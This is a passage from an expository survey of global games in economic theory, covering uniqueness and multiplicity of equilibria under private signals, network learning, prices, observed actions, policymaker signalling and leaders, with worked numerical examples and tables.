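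Chassang proves that this can't happen in families of two-player, two-action games that meet three conditions. The payoffs of all the games must satisfy a common continuity bound in θ, the dominance regions must begin within common bounds, and near the range where coordination matters, the gain from cooperating must rise with θ at least at some fixed rate. Below a single noise level, every game in the family then has a unique equilibrium, and the cutoffs approach the risk-dominant ones at a common rate as the noise shrinks. An economist can therefore work out the cutoff for any given future value, and then look for a future value consistent with that cutoff.

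More than one such value may exist. Suppose two partners decide each period whether to stay or leave, and the partnership ends if either leaves. A partner who leaves gets 0, and one who stays alone gets θ − 1. If both stay, each gets θ + W, where W is the discounted value of the partnership's future. With very precise signals, a partner stays if θ is above (1 − W)/2.

Suppose θ is drawn anew each period and is almost always close to 0.3, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the partners expect the partnership to end, W is about 0 and the cutoff is 0.5, so they leave. If they expect to stay together, W is about 0.9 × 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 2.7 and the cutoff is −0.85, so they stay. The partnership as a whole therefore has two equilibria, even though each period's game has a unique equilibrium once W is fixed.

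Private information still narrows the range of equilibria. If θ were common knowledge, partners with W = 2.7 could stay together through any period in which θ was above −2.7. With private signals, they separate if θ falls below −0.85, even when it is above −2.7 and both would be better off staying together. Chassang's second essay finds that, in a general class of games with exit, the fear of failing to coordinate likewise reduces the range of equilibria and makes the most efficient cooperation impossible, but doesn't always leave a single equilibrium.

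### Learning from a network

Players can also gather private information by hearing from people further and further away. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) studies infinitely many people in a social network, each of whom only needs to coordinate with their own neighbours. The state is high or low with equal probability. A safe action pays 0, while a risky one pays off only if the state is high and all of a person's neighbours take it too. The risky action is worth taking if the probability of this is at least q.

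Each person receives a signal that is correct with probability p > 1/2, and then sees the signals of everyone within r steps in the network. As r grows, each person becomes almost certain of the state, but whether they can coordinate depends on the shape of the network.

On a line, each person sees one signal that a given neighbour doesn't. If r is 1,000, two neighbours share 2,000 of their 2,001 signals, yet the remaining one can prevent coordination. Suppose p = 0.7, q = 0.75 and someone's signals are bad enough for them to play safe. A neighbour sees all but one of these signals and thinks the unseen one has a probability of at least 0.3 of keeping this person on the safe action. The neighbour therefore gives the risky action at most a 0.7 chance of success, which is below q, and also plays safe. The same reasoning applies to each next person along the line until it reaches people whose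 signals are all good.

Rospuskova and colleagues prove that this happens in any network with a bottleneck. A bottleneck is a path along which each person sees at most m signals that the previous person doesn't, and which is long enough that the people at its two ends see no signals in common. If q is above 1 − (1 − p)^m, everyone in the network takes the safe action in the only equilibrium. On a line, m is 1 for every r, so seeing further never helps when q is above p.

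On a two-dimensional grid, each person sees 2r + 1 signals that a given neighbour doesn't, or 2,001 when r is 1,000. In the high state, the share of these signals that are good is about 70 percent, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The neighbour can therefore predict that share fairly well.

The general theorem uses the areas of the network that lie within view of every member of some finite group. It requires three conditions:

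- If such an area makes up at least a given share of what one person sees, the part that a neighbour can't see is either empty or contains at least δr people, where δ is positive and depends only on that share.
- The number of such areas within one person's view grows more slowly than exponentially in r.
- The numbers of people that any two members of the network can see differ by at most a constant factor.

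Under these conditions, the network has what the paper calls network common learning. When the state is high, as r grows, the probability that a given person is confident enough in the high state, in their neighbours' confidence, in their neighbours' neighbours' confidence and so on approaches 1 for every q below 1. An equilibrium then exists in which people almost always take the risky action in the high state and the safe one in the low state.

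The theorem is stated in terms of separate areas because a person can see many good signals overall and still know that a neighbour sees too few. In the equilibrium constructed in the proof, people take the risky action only when every large area they can see has enough good signals.

Common learning makes efficient coordination possible on the grid, but everyone playing safe is always an equilibrium too, because no signal makes the risky action dominant. The grid therefore has at least two equilibria when r is large, while the line has only the inefficient one when q is above p. Rospuskova and colleagues leave open what happens in networks that meet neither theorem's conditions.

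## Learning from prices, other players' actions and leaders

Friends in a network learn from signals that don't depend on what anyone does. Traders, depositors and citizens also learn from other players' actions, by watching prices, queues outside banks and governments' attempts to defend themselves. How much they learn from these actions depends on what the other players know and expect.

### Atkeson's objection

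Global games need players whose beliefs differ. Andrew Atkeson (2001), in a comment on Morris and Shin's *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, asked how their beliefs could still differ in an economy with asset markets. In his example, a crowd decides whether to riot, and each person has a private signal of how strong the police are. Suppose everyone can also see the price of an asset whose payout depends on the insurance claims after the riot. If the price reflects the payout, it has one value when the crowd is about to win and another when it is about to lose. Everyone can then work out the result from the price, so nobody has a reason to rely on a private signal. A theorist who assumes that the price doesn't reveal the result has to explain why.

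Atkeson admits that rioters are unlikely to check asset prices. Currency speculators, however, certainly look at interest rates and the prices of currency options.

### Why better private information makes prices more precise

In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning (2006) study a price that reveals only part of what traders know. Players have a flat prior and private signals of precision β. Before playing the regime-change game, they trade an asset that will pay θ. Its supply is random and nobody observes it, so a low price could mean either bad news about θ or a large supply.

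Suppose the price p works like a public signal of θ with precision α. A trader with signal x then estimates θ as (βx + αp)/(α + β), with variance 1/(α + β). In the model, traders buy an amount equal to the expected profit per unit divided by the variance and by their risk aversion, a. This amount simplifies to

β(x − p)/a.

A trader with better information therefore responds more strongly to any gap between the signal and the price. Across all traders, the average signal is θ, so total demand is β(θ − p)/a. Setting this equal to a supply of sε, where s is the standard deviation of supply and ε is a standard normal variable, gives

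p = θ − (κ/β) × ε, with κ = a × s.

The price is indeed a noisy signal of θ. Its precision, which Kuhle's variant with a share price also uses, is

α = β²/κ².

If private precision doubles, the precision of the price quadruples. In the static game, uniqueness requires √β/α to be at least 0.40. With σ = 1/√β for the standard deviation of private errors, this condition becomes

κ²σ³ ≥ 0.40.

More precise private signals make σ smaller, so they work against uniqueness. The table compares a price, when κ = 1, with a public signal whose standard deviation is always 0.5.

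| Standard deviation of private errors | Equilibria with the fixed public signal | Standard deviation of the price's error | Equilibria with the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can be several | 1 | One |
| 0.8 | Can be several | 0.64 | One |
| 0.5 | One | 0.25 | Can be several |
| 0.1 | One | 0.01 | Can be several |

Rank beliefs explain the difference. In the last row, a player whose signal is 0.1 above the fixed public signal thinks there is a 51 percent chance that another player's signal is lower. If the public signal is the price instead, the chance is 84 percent, because the price is so close to θ that the player can tell their own error was probably positive.

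As the private errors vanish, every θ between 0 and 1 again has one equilibrium in which the status quo falls and another in which it survives.

Better information can also make the outcome less predictable while the equilibrium is still unique. If attacking costs 1/2 and κ = 1, the strongest status quo that falls is Φ(ε/σ). When the supply of the asset is one standard deviation above average, the price is low and players attack more, so this threshold is 0.84 if σ is 1 and 0.89 if σ is 0.8. When supply is one standard deviation below average, the thresholds are 0.16 and 0.11. More precise signals thus give random trading more influence over the outcome. (The article prints the ratio of the two kinds of noise upside down in this formula, but its conclusion is right.)

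### How general the result is

As the precision of private signals, β, increases, multiple equilibria return only if public precision grows faster than √β. The precision of the price grows with β², much faster than necessary. A 2005 version of *Crises and Prices* gives a simpler example, a talk show on which N randomly chosen people announce their signals, making public precision Nβ. Even with one guest, there can be several equilibria once the standard deviation of private errors is below 0.40.

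The result can fail if the asset's payout depends only partly on θ, because the price then never reveals θ exactly. If the standard deviation of the price's error can't fall below 0.1, for example, the equilibrium is unique again once private errors have a standard deviation below 0.025. There may still be several equilibria at moderate levels of noise.

Whether the attack affects the asset's payout also matters. Angeletos and Werning consider an asset that pays less when more people attack. Suppose κ = 1, σ = 0.2, attacking costs 1/2, θ is 0.5 and supply is average. By their equations, three prices are possible: 4.9, 0 and −4.9. At a price of 4.9, players conclude that the status quo is strong, almost nobody attacks, and the asset pays 4.9. At −4.9, almost everyone attacks and the asset pays −4.9. Each price leads to only one pattern of attack, but the equilibrium is not unique because any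 of the three prices can occur.

This happens because a higher price discourages the attack and so raises the payout, which can make traders want to buy more as the price rises. There are several equilibria when κ²σ is below 0.40, and they remain even with the extra noise in the payout that restores uniqueness in the first model.

In *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski (2005) model a currency attack in which the market determines the domestic interest rate. This rate is the return that speculators give up when they attack, it can affect whether the central bank wants to keep the peg, and it reveals some of what investors know. Heavy selling may raise the rate and make further selling more expensive, which can discourage an attack. But high rates also make the peg costly to keep, which can help an attack succeed.

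Hellwig and colleagues find several equilibria when high interest rates cause the devaluation. They also find them when a loss of reserves causes it, if the supply of domestic assets responds strongly enough to the interest rate and shocks to the bond supply are small. In the version published in 2006, they conclude that adding noisy private signals removes the multiplicity only in special cases. Here multiple equilibria come from the way interest rates affect payoffs and asset markets, so they don't depend only on how precise a signal the price is.

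In slides from 2007, Morris and colleagues respond to this criticism by restating the conditions for uniqueness in terms of rank beliefs. They also respond to an objection they credit to Sims (2005), that debates about relative precision mean little if we don't know what the signals are in real life. Uniqueness holds when players have the same rank beliefs, and also when rank beliefs fall as signals rise. This makes the theory more general but doesn't remove Atkeson's problem, because a price helps players work out whether their signal is unusually high or low.

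### Watching other players

Depositors may learn more from a queue outside the bank than from any price. Angeletos and Werning also analyse a version of the game without an asset, in which everyone sees the same noisy measure of the attack before deciding whether to join it. More precise private signals make the attack depend more closely on θ, which makes this measure more informative about θ too. As a result, the game again has several equilibria when noise is small.

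In *Observing Actions in Global Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2021), each player instead has a private view of what the others are doing. We might expect this to preserve uniqueness, as private signals of θ do. But signals of θ reveal surprisingly little about actions. In the standard game with a flat prior, the attacking share is A = Φ(√β(x\* − θ)), so a player with signal x can calculate

√β(x\* − x) = Φ⁻¹(A) − error,

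where the error always has a standard deviation of 1. More precise signals of θ therefore never give players a better measure of the attack on this scale.

A direct signal of the attack can do so. Suppose each player's only signal is A − θ plus a normal error with precision β, and players attack when this signal is above z. The attacking share must then satisfy

A = Φ(√β(A − θ − z)).

If β is above 2π (a standard deviation below 0.40), the right-hand side can rise faster than A, so several shares can solve the equation. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.2, θ is 0.5 and z is 0, attacks by 0.7, 50 and 99.3 percent of players are all consistent with what players see. If a few more players join the 50 percent, others notice and join too, until nearly everyone is attacking.

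Players may also have separate signals of θ and of the attack. If the errors in the signal of the attack are always smaller than 1/2, players can always distinguish an attack by everyone from an attack by no one. They can then coordinate on attacking up to any θ between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

In the table, σ is again the standard deviation of errors in private signals of θ, and all players have a flat prior.

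| What players see | Several equilibria when |
|---|---|
| Private signals of θ only | Never |
| Also the price of an asset that pays θ | κ²σ³ is below 0.40 |
| Also the price of an asset whose payout falls with the attack | κ²σ is below 0.40 |
| Also a public measure of Φ⁻¹(A) whose noise has standard deviation v | v²σ is below 0.40 |
| Only a private signal of A − θ | Its standard deviation is below 0.40 |

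In the last two rows, players respond to the same actions they observe, which isn't possible if everyone moves once and at the same time. Grafenhofer and Kuhle interpret the equilibrium as a queue outside a bank that hasn't opened yet. People can join or leave freely, much as politicians can change their minds after a test vote, and the equilibrium is the queue once it has stopped changing. Angeletos and Werning reach similar results in a version where one group moves first and a later group sees a noisy public measure of what the first group did.

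Grafenhofer and Kuhle argue that private signals of past or irreversible actions work like signals of θ, so precise ones favour a unique equilibrium. This argument requires the information to stay private, so it does not apply to the news that a status quo has survived an attack, which is public.

### A defence that reveals strength

Governments often raise interest rates or spend reserves to defend a currency. If a government does this only when it expects to succeed, speculators can infer from the defence that it expects to succeed. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) shows that this signalling creates several equilibria. *Selection-Free Predictions in Global Games with Endogenous Information and Multiple Equilibria* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2012) extends the model to a wider class of games.

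In a simple example, a policymaker knows θ and gains θ if the status quo survives and nothing if it falls. Before the players move, the policymaker can spend any amount on a visible defence. The defence neither strengthens the status quo nor raises the cost of attacking, so it matters only through what players infer from it. Players have a flat prior and private signals whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and attacking costs 1/2.

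In equilibrium, nobody attacks after a defence. A policymaker who expected the status quo to fall anyway would not have spent money defending it, so players who see a defence know that the status quo will survive. Every policymaker who defends spends the same amount, the smallest that stops the attack.

That amount depends on what players expect. Suppose they stop attacking only if the policymaker spends at least 0.2. The outcomes are then as follows:

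- If θ is below 0.2, surviving isn't worth the cost, so the policymaker doesn't defend and the status quo falls.
- If θ is between 0.2 and about 0.30, the policymaker spends 0.2 and nobody attacks.
- If θ is above 0.30, the policymaker doesn't need a defence. Players who see none attack only if their signals are below about 0.25, and too few have such low signals.

The players could just as well expect a defence of 0.1 or 0.4. Any defence up to 0.5 can be part of an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the policymaker never defends and every status quo up to 0.5 falls. If the policymaker had to choose the defence before learning θ, the choice would reveal nothing about θ and the equilibrium would be unique.

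### A leader with the same interests

Kyriazis and Lou (2022), in *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games*, find that a visible first move can instead remove multiplicity. Their leader and n followers all have the payoffs of the investment game, in which anyone who invests gets θ − 1 plus the share of the others who invest. The leader knows θ and makes an irreversible choice. Each follower sees that choice and a private signal of θ before choosing.

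In the only monotone equilibrium, the leader invests when θ is above 0 and all the followers copy the leader. This outcome is efficient, and it is also the only rationalizable one if the followers' signals are noisy enough. With two followers, the standard deviation of the errors in their signals must be above about 0.17.

The leader loses by investing when θ is below 0, even if everyone else invests, so followers who see the leader invest know that θ is above 0. Staying out is then not dominant for any follower, so deletion of dominated strategies can only start with followers whose signals are high enough that they invest whatever the others do.

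Whether deletion reaches everyone depends on how precise the followers' signals are. With two followers, a follower at a cutoff x is indifferent when

x + σλ(x/σ) = (1/4) × Φ(x/σ),

where λ is the normal density divided by Φ. The left-hand side is the follower's estimate of θ after seeing the leader invest. The right-hand side is the expected loss from the other follower staying out. If the signals are noisy, learning that θ is above 0 raises the estimate so much that the equation has no solution, and deletion continues until every follower invests.

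If σ is 0.1, deletion stops at a signal of about 0.25. Followers with lower signals may stay out, so a leader who sees θ between 0 and about 0.30 can justify either action. By the same equation, the noise required for uniqueness rises to about 0.26 with four followers and approaches 0.34 as their number grows. Very precise signals bring back several rationalizable outcomes, which reverses the usual result.

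Kyriazis and Lou attribute the contrast with the policymaker's game mainly to incentives. Their leader wants to invest in the same projects as the followers. A leader who sees θ above 1 will invest whatever the followers do, so investing is always good news. A policymaker wants to stop the attack even when players would gain from attacking. Defending lowers the policymaker's own payoff and is useful only for influencing the players. The strongest policymakers don't need to defend, so no type is certain to do so, and how large a defence has to be depends on players' expectations.

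The leader's game has a unique rationalizable outcome only when the followers are poorly informed, while the policymaker's game has several equilibria at any level of noise. If the leader's signal is noisy too, the monotone equilibrium is still unique but no longer fully efficient. Other rationalizable outcomes disappear if the noise is large enough.

### Predictions that hold in every equilibrium

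The policymaker's game has several equilibria, and Angeletos and Pavan again use deletion to look for features that all of them share. The strongest policymakers never defend, so players with very high signals don't attack when they see no defence. Slightly weaker policymakers then don't need to defend either, and the same reasoning applies to successively weaker ones.

One prediction is that better-informed players make defences rarer. In the simple case above, let d be the defence that stops the attack and h the highest θ at which the policymaker uses it. A player who sees no defence knows that θ is either below d, so that the status quo will fall, or above h, so that it will survive. With an attack cost of 1/2, the player is indifferent when the two are equally likely, which happens at a signal halfway between d and h. At θ = h, the share of players with lower signals must be just large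 enough to bring down the status quo, so

Φ((d − h)/(2σ)) = h.

Solving this for h gives the following results.

| Defence needed, d | Falls if θ is below | Defends if θ is between (errors of 0.1) | Defends if θ is between (errors of 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.241 | 0.1 and 0.123 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.303 | 0.2 and 0.216 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.368 | 0.3 and 0.310 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.434 | 0.4 and 0.405 |

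In every equilibrium, the width of the range of θ in which the policymaker defends shrinks towards zero as the errors vanish. For any d, the range is at most about 0.18 wide when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and at most about 0.036 wide when the standard deviation is 0.01.

An outside observer can use this without knowing which equilibrium the players have chosen. Suppose the observer considers every d between 0 and 0.5 equally likely, and θ is 0.3. The status quo falls if d is above 0.3, which has a probability of 40 percent whether the standard deviation of the errors is 0.1 or 0.01. But reducing the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the probability of a defence from 21 to 2 percent and raises the probability that the status quo survives without one from 39 to 58 percent.

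These probabilities depend on the assumption that better information doesn't change which equilibrium players choose, which the model doesn't guarantee. The limits on the width of the range hold without that assumption.

Other predictions also hold in every equilibrium. A stronger status quo is never more likely to fall than a weaker one, and in the example none with a strength above 0.5 falls. Policymakers defend the status quo only when its strength is intermediate. None of these predictions would follow if everyone knew θ exactly.

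Angeletos and Pavan can't rule out that some richer change in players' information would leave only one equilibrium. But if different changes select different equilibria, as in Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem, an observer who doesn't know which change applies is just as uncertain about the outcome as before.
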